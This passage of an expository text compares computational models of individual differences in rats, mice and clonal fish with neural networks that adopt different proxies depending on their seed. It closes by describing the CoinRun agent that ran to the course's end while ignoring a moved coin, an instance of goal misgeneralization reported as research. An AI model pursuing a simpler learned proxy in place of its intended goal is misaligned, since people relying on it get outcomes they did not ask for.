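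### Mixing the two systems

A weight *ω*, between 0 and 1, determines how much each system contributes:

*P*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *ω*)*A*(*s*, *a*) + *ωV*(*f*(*s*, *a*))

The simulated rat then chooses with probabilities given by the softmax rule, where *τ* is the temperature:

*p*(*a*) = exp(*P*(*s*, *a*)/*τ*) / the sum over all actions *a*′ of exp(*P*(*s*, *a*′)/*τ*)

Suppose the planning advantages are 0 for the cup and −0.2 for the lever, and the feature values are 0.4 for the cup and 0.8 for the lever. With a temperature of 0.1, and ignoring exploration, the choices are:

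| *ω* | *P* for the cup | *P* for the lever | Probability of choosing the lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0 | 31% |
| 1/3 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 94% |

Both systems contribute to every choice, and changing *ω* shifts the rat smoothly from cup to lever. The temperature also affects how divided a population looks. A rat with an *ω* of 0.4 would choose the lever on 60% of trials at a temperature of 0.1, but on 88% at 0.02. A smooth spread of *ω* could therefore produce the clustering towards both ends that Meyer and colleagues found in real rats.

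### What the model reproduces

Lesaint and colleagues fitted the model to how often real sign-trackers, goal-trackers and intermediates approached the lever and the cup. They then tested it on other results without refitting.

One test of the model used dopamine measurements that Flagel and colleagues had made in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain. In sign-trackers, the burst of dopamine moved over training from the arrival of the food to the appearance of the lever, as a reward prediction error should. In goal-trackers, bursts occurred at both times throughout training. The feature system's prediction errors show the same difference. A simulated sign-tracker assigns the food's value to the lever, so eventually only the lever's appearance is a surprise. A simulated goal-tracker keeps lowering its estimate of the cup's value between trials, so food in the cup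 never becomes fully expected.

Another test involved flupentixol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. Flagel and colleagues gave it to rats from lines bred to sign-track or goal-track before each of seven training sessions. Neither group showed its usual response. In the next session, without the drug, the goal-trackers performed like goal-trackers that had never received it, while the sign-trackers behaved like untrained rats. In the model, the drug shrinks the prediction errors, which stops the feature system from learning, and raises the temperature, which makes choices more random. The planning system keeps learning, and its effect on behaviour appears once the drug is gone.

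The planning system also learns from an error, *r* − *R*, when it estimates immediate rewards, so this explanation works only if that error does not depend on dopamine. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* describes some support from a human brain-imaging study, in which sign-tracking seemed to depend on model-free, dopamine-dependent learning and goal-tracking more on model-based learning. However, that study identified sign-trackers by how a reward cue affected their other actions, which is quite different from watching a rat bite a lever.

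The model matches the data less well when flupentixol is given after training. In real rats, the drug reduces sign-tracking and leaves goal-tracking about the same when it is given in the nucleus accumbens core. In the simulation, goal-tracking rises, because the softmax rule always selects some action and a simulated rat that stops choosing the lever must do something else. The simulated rats also need new training before the drug has any effect, whereas real rats change on the first trial.

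### Why an ordinary model-free system is not enough

Lesaint and colleagues also tried other pairs of systems, two of which add a "bonus" to the value of approaching an object.

| Systems combined | Sign-tracking and goal-tracking | Dopamine patterns | Flupentixol during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and feature values | Reproduced | Reproduced | Reproduced |
| Ordinary model-free and feature values | Reproduced | Reproduced | Not reproduced |
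| Ordinary model-free and a bonus for the lever | Reproduced | Not reproduced | Not reproduced |
| Ordinary model-free and bonuses for lever and cup | Reproduced | Not reproduced | Not reproduced |
| Planning and ordinary model-free | Not reproduced | Not tested | Not tested |

The last combination fails because both systems converge on the same values. An ordinary model-free system learns from experience that going to the cup is worth 0.64 and going to the lever about 0.51, and the planner calculates the same numbers. Going to the cup therefore has the higher value in the mixture, whatever the weight. To produce two types of rat, the two systems must rank the actions differently.

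Four of the five combinations fit the rats' choices, so those choices alone could not show which mechanism was right. This is another case of underspecification, this time in a scientific model. The dopamine and drug experiments provided the tests to distinguish the mechanisms.

The evidence that one parameter is enough is also weaker than it first appears, because Lesaint and colleagues fitted each group separately for their main results. The values of *ω* were 0.499 for sign-trackers, 0.276 for intermediates and 0.048 for goal-trackers, but the other parameters differed too. The learning rate was 0.895 for goal-trackers and 0.031 for sign-trackers, and the groups started with different values for approaching the lever, approaching the cup and exploring. In a second fit, only *ω* varied, at 0.5, 0.375 and 0.05. The model still reproduced the general pattern of behaviour and dopamine, but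 less closely, and Lesaint and colleagues report no drug experiments for this fit.

### Changing the time between trials

Lesaint and colleagues predicted that if a rat lowers its estimate of the cup's value each time it finds the cup empty, it should goal-track more when it has less time to check between trials. Lee, Gentry and colleagues tested this prediction in *Manipulating the revision of reward value during the intertrial interval* (2018) by training rats with either short or long intervals between trials. The rats with long intervals sign-tracked more.

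In *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking*, Cinotti, Marchand and colleagues (2019) simulated the experiment with 20 rats that differed only in *ω*. They ran each rat with both short intervals (*u* = 0.01) and long ones (*u* = 0.1). On a scale like the PavCA index, the average score was below −0.74 with short intervals and above 0.51 with long ones.

The size of this effect follows from the equations. In the final version of Cinotti and colleagues' model, even a rat that always goes to the lever updates the cup's value when it eats. With their learning rate of 0.03, that value moves 3% of the way towards 1 at each meal, then falls by 1% or 10% before the next trial. If *x* is the cup's value when the lever appears, it settles where

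*x* = (1 − *u*)(0.97*x* + 0.03)

which gives 0.75 for short intervals and 0.21 for long ones. The lever's value for such a rat settles at about 0.67 either way, so the feature system favours the lever after long intervals and the cup after short ones.

The interval changes a rat's behaviour without changing its *ω*. In the worked example, raising the cup's value from 0.4 to 0.7 raises the threshold for mostly sign-tracking from an *ω* of 1/3 to 2/3, so a rat with an *ω* of 0.5 would go from mostly sign-tracking to mostly goal-tracking. Qin and colleagues did something comparable with networks when they altered the sentences in the copying task.

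Cinotti and colleagues point out that short enough intervals could turn every rat into a goal-tracker, including "latent" sign-trackers with a high *ω*, but long intervals could not turn every rat into a sign-tracker, because a rat that relies almost entirely on planning is insensitive to the cup's feature value. Testing this asymmetry would be more informative than repeating the original experiment, since a model with only the feature system also predicts more goal-tracking after short intervals.

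The model does not reproduce one of Lee and colleagues' results. After training with short intervals, their rats went to the cup in the first four seconds of the cue and to the lever in the last four. When Cinotti and colleagues let simulated rats change target halfway through the cue, the simulated rats went to the lever first and then the cup. Cinotti and colleagues suggest that real rats go back to the lever because they are still uncertain of its value, but the model has no mechanism for this.

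### A rival account with one learning process

Honey, Dwyer and Iliescu (2020), in *Individual variation in the vigor and form of Pavlovian conditioned responses*, explain both responses with a single learning process. In their model, called HeiDI, a rat links the lever to the food and the food back to the lever. Rats differ in how intense the lever and the food seem to them. Let *c* be the perceived intensity of the lever and *d* that of the food, both between 0 and 1 and fixed for a given rat. Each pairing of the two changes the links as follows:

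- lever-to-food link: *L* ← *L* + *c*(*d* − *L*)
- food-to-lever link: *M* ← *M* + *d*(*c* − *M*)

With enough training, *L* therefore approaches *d* and *M* approaches *c*. When the lever appears, the total strength of the response is *L* + *LM*. A share *c*/(*c* + *L*) of it goes to the lever and the rest to the food cup.

Suppose *d* is 0.5. If *c* is 0.7, the total after training is 0.85, with about 0.50 going to the lever and 0.35 to the cup. If *c* is 0.3, the total is 0.65, with about 0.24 going to the lever and 0.41 to the cup. So the same learning produces a sign-tracker or a goal-tracker, depending on whether the lever or the food seems more intense.

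In HeiDI, two responses can also change at different rates without separate learning systems. Suppose *c* and *d* are both 0.5, so a trained rat divides its response equally, with 0.375 for each target. If the food stops and *L* falls by half, the response to the cup falls by two-thirds but the response to the lever by only one-third. Iliescu, Hall and colleagues found a difference in the same direction when they swapped the two levers, although the rats' lever pressing hardly changed.

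The two models make different predictions about what happens when a rat likes the food more. In Lesaint and colleagues' model, doubling the food's value doubles both the learned advantages and the feature values. The rat becomes more decisive, but the value of *ω* at which it switches between sign-tracking and goal-tracking stays the same. In HeiDI, a more intense food strengthens *L* and shifts the response towards the cup. Evidence from Patitucci and colleagues favours HeiDI, since rats that seemed to like sugar water more also goal-tracked more when a lever predicted it.

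Patitucci and colleagues' experiment with two levers and two foods is also a problem for a fixed *ω*, which should give a rat a similar bias toward sign-tracking or goal-tracking on both levers. They found almost no correlation between a rat's biases on the two levers. Honey and colleagues explain this by supposing that a rat perceives the two foods differently. But *c* should be similar for two similar levers, so HeiDI also implies some consistency unless rats differ little in how they perceive levers. Honey and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence about the effect of the lever's perceived intensity and do not know why rats would differ in either quantity.

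They do have indirect evidence from earlier experiments, in which rats favoured the lever early in the cue and the cup later on. This is what we would expect if the lever seems less intense the longer it is present. But Lee and colleagues' rats did the reverse after short intervals, which is hard to explain with either model.

Cinotti and colleagues discuss a finding by Derman and colleagues that also seems to favour a single process. Rats that had learned to go to the cup when they heard a tone did not then develop sign-tracking to a lever. In HeiDI, cues that occur together compete for the same link to the food, so the lever can gain little when the tone already predicts food. Cinotti and colleagues reply that these rats may all have been latent sign-trackers using the feature system for both cues. Derman and colleagues had no group of goal-trackers to compare them with.

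The effect of flupentixol is harder to explain with HeiDI. Both responses depend on the lever-to-food link, so a drug that prevented this link from forming should prevent both. Honey and colleagues would need a further assumption to explain why only the sign-trackers had failed to learn. At present, Lesaint and colleagues' model better explains the role of dopamine, while HeiDI better explains the role of the food.

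### A differing parameter and a differing starting point

In both models, lasting differences between rats come from values fixed before training, *ω* in one model and the perceived intensities in the other. Networks that differ only by seed have no equivalent setting, since they share a learning rate, architecture and loss. Retrained networks don't appear in either paper, so this comparison is an inference from the equations.

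In Lesaint and colleagues' model, two simulated rats with the same parameters but different starting values would usually end up alike. Each update removes a fraction *α* of the gap between a value and its target, so with a learning rate of 0.2, only about 1% of an initial difference remains after 20 updates. The difference would last only if one rat avoided an object so consistently that it never corrected its estimate. Because learning erases most other differences between the simulated rats, the model needs *ω* to produce lasting ones.

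A network's learning may not erase them. In the linear cow-and-camel model, the initial difference between the two weights, *u* and *v*, survives training. One can rewrite that model to look like the rat model. If *ω* stands for *v*/(*u* + *v*), the score becomes

(*u* + *v*)[(1 − *ω*)*a* + *ωb*]

which is a weighted mixture of the animal and the background. But this *ω* only summarises the current weights, and it moves during training. If *u* − *v* is 0.4, *ω* is 0.3 when the weights add up to 1 and 0.45 when they add up to 4, although the network labels a cow on sand the same way throughout. One can calculate such a ratio for any two features, so its existence doesn't show that the network has anything like a rat's *ω*.

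A true counterpart in neural networks would have to meet stricter conditions. Researchers would have to find the same two mechanisms in every run, for example one that uses the animal and one that uses the background, each able to produce an answer by itself. They would also need to find a quantity that sets the balance between them and differs from run to run. Changing only that quantity in a trained network should gradually shift its reliance from one feature to the other without affecting its accuracy on ordinary examples. To match the rat model fully, the quantity would also have to differ before training and stay fixed during it, so that copying it from one untrained network to another would also transfer the tendency that appears after training.

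The copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained meet at most some of these conditions. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues traced the difference between good and bad copies to the last few layers, where one might look for a balance of this kind. But if two copies differed only in one such balance, averaging their weights should give a network with an intermediate balance and normal accuracy on the ordinary task. Juneja and colleagues found that blending the weights of copies from different clusters gave networks that did worse on that task, so those copies must differ in more than one balance.

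## Mice that learn one task in different ways, and the deep network that reproduces them

Research on mice suggests that small initial differences and chance events during training can make animals differ, much as networks with different seeds do, without a fixed setting like *ω* in Lesaint and colleagues' model.

### Why inbred mice are a closer match

Many laboratory mice belong to inbred strains, whose members have nearly the same genes because breeders have mated close relatives for many generations. Outbred rats differ genetically, and Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that even rats sold under the same name varied by supplier and colony. Two mice of one inbred strain are therefore more like two training runs with the same architecture and settings than two outbred rats are. The match isn't perfect, because no two mice have exactly the same conditions in the womb or in early life. *Nonshared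 environment* describes wide differences within inbred strains even under highly standardised conditions. Nearly all of the variation due to environment is between littermates rather than between litters, so it can't come mainly from conditions that a whole litter shares.

The most direct link to the rat experiments is *Compromised NMDA/Glutamate Receptor Expression in Dopaminergic Neurons Impairs Instrumental Learning*, which reports on mice that were genetically identical within each experimental group. When a lever signalled food, most of the mice began by goal-tracking. About 20–25% then became sign-trackers, some pressing the lever several hundred times a session. Some kept going to the food, while others did both.

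A population can therefore divide into sign-trackers and goal-trackers without genetic differences between individuals. This is consistent with the modest heritability in rats, since genes may be one influence among several. Sign-tracking seemed rarer in these mice than in rats, and seemed to start later. The mice's shared genes may determine how likely sign-tracking is, while something else determines which mice do it.

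### One task, several strategies

Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, trained 40 male mice of the inbred strain C57BL/6J, following them from their first day on a task until they were good at it. Each mouse's head was fixed in place facing a screen, and its front paws rested on a wheel. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right, and the mouse earned a drop of water by turning the wheel to bring the pattern to the centre. On some trials the screen stayed blank, and turning the wheel either way had a 50% chance of earning water.

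These mice were trained on the full task from the first day. Trainers often start with an easier version and make it harder, but here the task never changed, so differences between the mice could not come from changes in the training. Thirty of the 40 mice reached 70% accuracy, taking a median of 19 days and 3,376 trials. The other ten did not, despite more than 4,300 trials each.

At first, the mice ignored the patterns. They responded faster over the first few days, and many increasingly favoured one side. Always choosing the same side is correct half the time, which is no worse than guessing. Later, some mice learned what to do for each pattern, while others learned about only one pattern and made the opposite choice whenever it was missing. The table shows how often three invented mice would choose right.

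| Strategy | Pattern on the left | Blank screen | Pattern on the right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the right-hand pattern | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Uses both patterns | 20% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Uses only the left-hand pattern | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The one-sided mice can do as well as the balanced mouse because at most one pattern appears on each trial. If the right-hand pattern is missing, the correct choice is left, except on blank trials, which have no correct choice. Liebana and colleagues found that real one-sided and balanced mice reached similar accuracy.

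This is an example of underspecification in an animal. The mice are a better match for networks than the rats, because they get water only for choosing correctly, regardless of how they arrive at the choice.

The three invented mice behave differently only when the screen is blank, so blank-screen trials can tell them apart. Unlike most such tests for networks, these trials are part of training from the first day and neither choice is wrong, so more practice on them gives the mice no reason to start choosing alike.

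The mice's strategies formed a continuum from one-sided to balanced. The researchers sorted the mice into three clusters to show the main trends, but the clusters aren't evidence of three distinct types.

### Early luck and later strategy

A mouse's early preference for one side strongly predicted its strategy weeks later. Mice tended to learn about the pattern on the side they had favoured in the first days. The more one-sided mice then reversed their preference. A mouse that relies on the right-hand pattern has to choose left whenever that pattern is missing, including when the screen is blank.

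To find the source of the early preferences, Liebana and colleagues fitted simple models to each mouse's choices over the first five days. The fullest model treated a preference as the sum of a fixed leaning, a part that changed from day to day, and a part that grew or shrank with reward. The researchers removed parts in turn and checked how well the rest explained the choices. A fixed leaning, which might be something like handedness, and the mouse's history of rewards together explained the choices best. That history depended partly on chance, because the computer randomly chose the order of the patterns and the rewards on blank trials.

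The fixed leaning is like a network's initial weights, and the random sequence of trials is like the order of its training examples.

However, this account of the causes rests on a statistical model of choices that the mice made freely. A stronger test would reward a randomly chosen half of the mice only for choosing right on early blank trials, and the other half only for choosing left. If reward history matters as the model suggests, more mice in the first group than in the second should end up relying on the right-hand pattern.

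### How a small difference grows

Liebana and colleagues used a deep network, which has more than one layer of adjustable weights, to explain why a mouse's early preference should affect its strategy weeks later. A much smaller example shows why depth matters.

Suppose a network has one input, always equal to 1, and two weights in a row, so its output is *w*₁*w*₂. If the correct output is 1, the loss is ½(1 − *w*₁*w*₂)², and each step of gradient descent changes the weights as follows:

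- *w*₁ ← *w*₁ + *αw*₂(1 − *w*₁*w*₂)
- *w*₂ ← *w*₂ + *αw*₁(1 − *w*₁*w*₂)

Here *α* is the learning rate. Each weight's change is proportional to the other weight, so if both are zero, neither changes, even though the output is wrong. This is a saddle point, where the updates are zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The loss falls if both weights increase together and rises if one increases while the other decreases.

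Learning is slow near a saddle point. With a learning rate of 0.1 and both weights starting at 0.01, the output is 0.03 after 30 steps, 0.36 after 45 and 0.93 after 60. A network with a single weight has no such plateau and would reach 0.96 after 30 steps.

Depth can also magnify a small initial difference. In the cow-and-camel model, the animal had weight *u* and the background had weight *v*. Now let each be the product of two equal weights, so that *u* = *p*² and *v* = *q*², and train the network until its output for a cow on grass, *u* + *v*, is 1. At each step, gradient descent multiplies *p* and *q* by the same factor:

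- *p* ← *p*[1 + *α*(1 − *u* − *v*)]
- *q* ← *q*[1 + *α*(1 − *u* − *v*)]

The ratio of *p* to *q* therefore never changes. If *p* starts at 0.02 and *q* at 0.01, *u* starts at 0.0004 and *v* at 0.0001. Because *p* remains twice *q*, *u* remains four times *v*, and training ends with *u* at 0.8 and *v* at 0.2. The difference between them grows from 0.0003 to 0.6, so the deep network clearly labels a cow on sand as a cow. In the original one-layer model, the difference would have stayed at 0.0003, leaving both weights close to 0.5 and the output for the same image very near the boundary between the two labels.

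In Lesaint and colleagues' model of rats, by contrast, learning erases most initial differences.

### The tutor-executor network

Liebana and colleagues' network has three inputs. Two indicate whether there is a pattern on the left or the right, and the third is always 1, standing for everything that stays the same between trials. Let *L* and *R* be 1 if the corresponding pattern is present and 0 if not. Each input passes through its own first-layer weight (*a*) and then through a second-layer weight (*b*) for each choice. The predicted reward for a choice *c*, left or right, is

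*Q*(*c*) = *a*₀*b*₀(*c*) + *La*ₗ*b*ₗ(*c*) + *Ra*ᵣ*b*ᵣ(*c*)

The network chooses with the softmax rule, then learns from the reward *r* through three prediction errors:

- total error: *r* − *Q*(*c*)
- stimulus error: *r* − [*La*ₗ*b*ₗ(*c*) + *Ra*ᵣ*b*ᵣ(*c*)]
- constant error: *r* − *a*₀*b*₀(*c*)

The total error changes the first layer. The two partial errors, each based on only some of the inputs, change the corresponding parts of the second layer. Liebana and colleagues call this a tutor-executor network because the first layer controls how quickly the second learns about each input.

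The network passes near several saddle points as it learns. One that happens to favour the right goes through these stages:

1. All its weights are close to zero, and it chooses almost at random.
2. The constant input predicts reward for choosing right, so the network usually chooses right whatever is on the screen.
3. The right-hand pattern also comes to predict reward for choosing right. The network is still making mostly right choices, so it has many chances to learn this.
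4. The constant input's support for choosing right weakens, because together with the pattern it predicts too much reward. The network tries left more often when the pattern is missing, and the constant input comes to predict reward for choosing left.

By the fourth stage, it uses only the right-hand pattern, as some mice do. A network that favours the left goes through the same stages with left and right swapped, while one with little early preference learns about both patterns.

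Small chance differences determine which route a network takes. In the simulations, the initial weights for left and right differ only by random amounts of around 0.0001. Nothing else in the model distinguishes left from right, so these differences and chance in the early trials must determine which side a network favours.

Simulated networks that failed to learn stayed near the early saddle points, which may explain why ten mice developed a side preference but never learned to use the patterns. Learning can progress on such a plateau without improving accuracy. Real mice began responding faster when there was a pattern while their choices were still no better than chance.

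When the researchers fixed the first layer, which makes the network shallow, it developed only balanced strategies and had no initial plateau. This is good evidence that a learner needs something equivalent to depth to behave like these mice. The evidence for the three separate errors is weaker, because a deep network that used only the total error also reproduced the mice's behaviour.

### Dopamine and partial errors

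Liebana and colleagues found evidence for partial errors by recording dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that is important for learned actions. Suppose a mouse that uses only the right-hand pattern sees the left-hand one, turns left and gets water, which counts as a reward of 1. If its constant input predicts a reward of 0.9 and the left-hand pattern predicts nothing, the total error is 0.1 but the stimulus error is 1. Dopamine behaved like the stimulus error. In one-sided mice, reward produced a large response after the pattern the mouse ignored and a small one after the pattern it used, even on days when the mouse was equally accurate with both.

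The researchers then used light to trigger dopamine release in this region after trained one-sided mice made wrong choices. This reduced accuracy only for the pattern that a mouse was using. When the mice received water after wrong choices instead, their behaviour changed on every kind of trial. A deep network with only a total error could not reproduce this difference. The tutor-executor network matched the results, but only after the researchers multiplied its learning rate by 1,000 on wrong choices with simulated dopamine and by 5 on wrong choices with water. It therefore explains the size of the changes less well than it explains which choices change.

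Throughout training, another five mice received light that suppressed dopamine release in the region. Their accuracy stayed at around 50%, but they still developed side preferences. The early preference therefore seems to depend less on this dopamine signal than the later learning about patterns does.

### What the network can and cannot explain

The researchers fitted the network's initial weights and softmax setting to the behaviour and dopamine of the three clusters of mice. They also gave the simulated mice different learning rates and initial connection strengths, choosing the spread by hand to produce a similar variety. The network shows that small differences can lead to one-sided strategies, but it doesn't independently predict how common those strategies should be.

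The result also depends on the network's wiring. A fully connected version, in which every input feeds every unit in the next layer, did not reproduce the mice's behaviour, but a version with full connections only among the pattern inputs did. Many artificial networks are fully connected, so we can't assume they take a similar route past saddle points. Liebana and colleagues also reproduced the variety of strategies with a larger network trained on images of the screen, but they kept its weights positive and based its starting point on the settings that had worked in the small network.

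In the network, the one-sided strategy is a saddle point, and only the balanced one is a minimum. Both can earn the same amount of water, but the network learns by improving its predictions of reward. A network that ignores the left-hand pattern expects the same reward for choosing left when that pattern is present as when the screen is blank. But choosing left is always rewarded in the first case and rewarded half the time in the second. The network could predict better by using both patterns, and with enough training it should do so. One-sidedness often persisted in the mice as they improved, but many had not reached their best performance when training ended. Some one-sided mice might therefore have been on a slower route to the balanced strategy.

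### Dopamine responses before any reward

Liebana and colleagues' network begins with almost no difference between the two sides, but a real mouse's brain may respond more strongly to one side before training. Pan-Vazquez, Sanchez Araujo and colleagues (2024) studied this with a similar wheel-turning task in *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories*. They trained 22 mice of both sexes from a cross of two genetically engineered lines. Both lines' formal names begin with "B6", which indicates a C57BL/6 background, but such lines can carry DNA from other strains, so these mice may have been less alike than those in the other experiment.

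Many of the mice also learned more about one side than the other. A preference for one side in the first five sessions predicted which pattern had more influence on a mouse's choices in sessions 16–20, with a correlation of 0.42, or about 17% of the variation. The early preference did not predict the later side preference, whereas Liebana and colleagues' one-sided mice tended to reverse their early preference.

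Before training, Pan-Vazquez and colleagues showed 18 of the mice the patterns with the wheel locked and no reward. Dopamine fibres in the dorsomedial striatum, next to the region Liebana and colleagues mainly studied, already responded to patterns on the opposite side of the screen, and more strongly to bold patterns than to faint ones. Mice with a larger difference between these two responses later relied more on patterns on that side. The difference did not predict learning about the other side or a general preference for one side, so it seems to be a separate influence from early bias.

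We can think of each mouse's brain as making some patterns more conspicuous than others. In the cow-and-camel example, the photographs determine how conspicuous the background is, so it is the same for every run. Deep networks can still differ from one another, because the seed sets the initial values of the first-layer weights, which affect how quickly a network learns about each input.

To test whether the dopamine response affects learning, Pan-Vazquez and colleagues used light to activate these fibres on one side of the brain in six mice, for a fifth of a second each time a pattern appeared on the opposite side of the screen. Over early training, accuracy on that side improved relative to the other side more than it did in seven control mice. This supports a causal role, but a side preference could produce the same result. A mouse that chose the right side more often would become more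 accurate with patterns on the right and less accurate with those on the left, without learning more about either. When Liebana and colleagues stimulated the same region as patterns appeared, their mice developed a preference for the side opposite the stimulation.

The two teams also got different results for the early response. Liebana and colleagues found no dopamine response in the dorsomedial striatum to the patterns in the first days of training. They suggest that their patterns may not have been salient enough at that stage. Their boldest patterns had half the contrast of Pan-Vazquez and colleagues' boldest. They also measured dopamine release, while the other team measured activity in the fibres that release it. How general the early response is will remain unclear until someone uses the same patterns and measurements in both strains.

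Neither team tested whether the mice were sign-trackers or goal-trackers. Their tasks were instrumental, so the water depended on what the mouse did, and a mouse that relies on the right-hand pattern isn't necessarily attracted to it. The experiments show how similar animals can come to solve one task differently, but sign-tracking could have different causes.

### Other genetically identical animals

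Individual differences also appear in animals that don't have to learn a task. The Amazon molly is an all-female fish that produces clones of itself. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, raised newborn clones in matching tanks, some isolated from birth and others kept with siblings for their first 7 or 28 days. At seven weeks, they measured how far each fish swam in an unfamiliar tank, repeating the test four times. Consistent differences between individuals accounted for about 30% of the variation in distance among the isolated fish, and time with siblings did not clearly change this share. In their *Author Correction* (2026), they report that they had assigned body sizes to the wrong fish, but that correcting this did not change the main findings.

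The differences may begin before birth. In *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022) put 26 clonal fish in separate tanks soon after birth and photographed each one every three seconds during the day for ten weeks. On the first day, differences between fish already accounted for about 65% of the variation in hourly swimming speed. These differences increased as the fish grew, and behaviour in the first week predicted behaviour in the tenth. Neither a fish's body size nor its mother explained the differences.

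Small early differences widen in a similar way in the deep cow-and-camel model. But the fish differed in how they swam, not in how they solved a problem, so they are evidence for lasting individuality but not for underspecification. Laskowski and colleagues acknowledge that something in the hours between birth and transfer to the tanks could have started the differences.

Surroundings can make inbred mice differ more from one another. *Social Determinants of Inter-Individual Variability and Vulnerability* describes 40 genetically identical mice that spent months in one complex enclosure and came to differ in how widely they explored. Those that explored more widely also had more new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. In *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018)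 compared 40 genetically identical females in such an enclosure with a group of 40 in standard cages. The complex enclosure made the mice vary more in some traits but not in others.

Living together can also change individual differences that had seemed stable. In *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality* (2018), Torquet, Marti and colleagues kept groups of C57BL/6J males in a large enclosure for two to three months. To drink, each mouse had to enter a small maze alone and choose between an arm with sugar water and an arm with plain water. The researchers swapped the bottles every few days. Most of the mice followed the sugar to some extent, but about 22% kept going to the same arm wherever the sugar was. Mice that switched arms less had more active dopamine neurons.

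Torquet and colleagues then regrouped the mice from two groups, putting the lowest switchers in one group and the highest switchers in the other. Within three weeks, each new group had its own range of low and high switchers. A mouse's earlier switching did not predict its later switching. Mice that had moved to the other enclosure tended to switch less than before, while those that had stayed tended to switch more. The movers had to adjust to a new place as well as new companions, so the change of companions may not fully explain the result. But the experiment shows that a difference can be consistent for weeks in one setting and disappear in another.

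### Whether random seeds are enough

Individual differences of this kind are easy to miss in simulations. Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* that reinforcement learning researchers usually train with several seeds but report only the best run or the average. This is a problem for biologists who use the same methods to explain animal behaviour, because they also need to explain individual animals.

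Govoni and colleagues are not convinced that randomness alone can consistently produce differences as wide as those between animals. They doubt that ordinary rewards are enough, because engineers who want varied behaviour often reward novelty or diversity directly. The retraining experiments partly resolve this doubt, since Feng and colleagues' language models came to differ widely with no reward for being different. Consistency is harder to establish, because those models' rankings shifted during training, whereas the clonal fish became more predictable with age.

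Govoni and colleagues also discuss path dependence, a mechanism in which early experience affects what an individual experiences later. Their example is the "hot stove effect": someone who burns a hand on one stove may avoid all stoves and never learn that most are safe. The same can happen with two options that each give a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. Suppose a learner starts by valuing both at 0.5, tries the left one and gets nothing. With a learning rate of 0.2, its estimate for the left falls to 0.4. At the typical softmax setting in Liebana and colleagues' simulations, the learner will now choose left only 29% of the time, so it will have fewer chances to correct that estimate.

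Reinforcement learning agents have this kind of feedback, but they usually lack other mechanisms that Govoni and colleagues propose, such as companions that respond to them or learning on several timescales at once. In the group's simulations, several equally successful strategies emerged when an evolutionary algorithm optimised a whole population. They say no one has yet tested whether the same variety would appear if each agent learned individually.

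## Forecasting which proxy a training run will adopt

A forecast about proxies can concern the odds over many runs or the outcome of one particular run, and the outcome can be much harder to predict than the odds. Suppose 98% of seeds produce a network that relies on colour and 2% produce one that relies on shape. Guessing "colour" every time is right for 98% of runs and requires no knowledge of the seed. If the split is 50:50, a forecaster can know the odds exactly and still do no better than chance on any one run.

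Predicting a run's proxy more accurately than by always guessing the more common one requires information about that run, such as its initial weights or its behaviour partway through training. This information can matter even when the split is 98:2. Always guessing "colour" would then be right 98% of the time but would miss every network that relies on shape, and those could be the harmful ones.

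### Preferences that most seeds share

Networks favour certain features with almost every seed. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures of simple objects whose colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. They then mixed the features up, for example by giving an object the colour of one label and the shape of another. With three labels, a network that uses only colour will match the colour label every time and the shape label a third of the time, by chance.

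All three network designs tested relied on colour far more than on any other clue, and this hardly varied across ten sets of initial weights. When colour was no longer available as a clue, the networks relied on size. On photographs of faces, they relied on ethnicity more than on gender or age, though this preference was less strong.

Scimeca and colleagues explain that training is more likely to arrive at a solution based on colour than on shape because far more settings of the weights solve the task by colour. They link this larger number of solutions to simplicity, since colour takes less information to describe. To make a network rely on a feature that networks rarely adopt, they had to train it on pictures in which only that feature gave the right answer.

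A forecast is also less likely to be right if it describes the proxy more precisely. Most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so "colour" would have been a fairly safe forecast. But agents trained on black backgrounds split about evenly between red and green lines, so a forecast that named the colour channel would have been wrong about half the time.

A network may prefer the less reliable of two features. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. They created data with two features, one of which was less predictive but more available because its signal was stronger. They then compared how much each network relied on that feature with how much the best possible classifier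 would.

When one feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and another did so 85% of the time but was 64 times as strong, networks relied too much on the stronger feature. This bias was larger in deeper networks. An image classifier showed the same bias on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. It relied too much on the circle when the circle was larger, even when the square's colour predicted the label better.

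Linear models showed little of this bias. In Hermann and colleagues' data, both features are sometimes wrong, so a linear model has a single best solution, and doubling the strength of a feature only halves its weight in that solution. The linear cow-and-camel model behaved differently because both of its features are always right. Many solutions are then perfect, and the route that training takes determines which one it reaches, which is why making the background twice as conspicuous eventually turned every seed into a background classifier.

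Availability could be practical for forecasting because researchers can measure it before training. In earlier work cited by Hermann and colleagues, Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images with two equally predictive features. The networks usually came to favour the feature that a linear readout could extract more accurately from the untrained network. A useful next test would be whether this also holds for individual seeds, so that a network whose initial weights happen to make shape easier to extract than colour would later rely on shape.

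### Guessing a goal before training

Availability is harder to compare between two goals than between two colours. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) proposes that reinforcement learning tends to select the simplest goal that succeeds in training. Its main example is CoinRun, a game in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with a coin always at the far end of the course. When they moved the coin, the agent ran to the end without trying to collect it. This fits the proposal, since "go to the end" is a simpler goal than "pick up the coin and go to the end".

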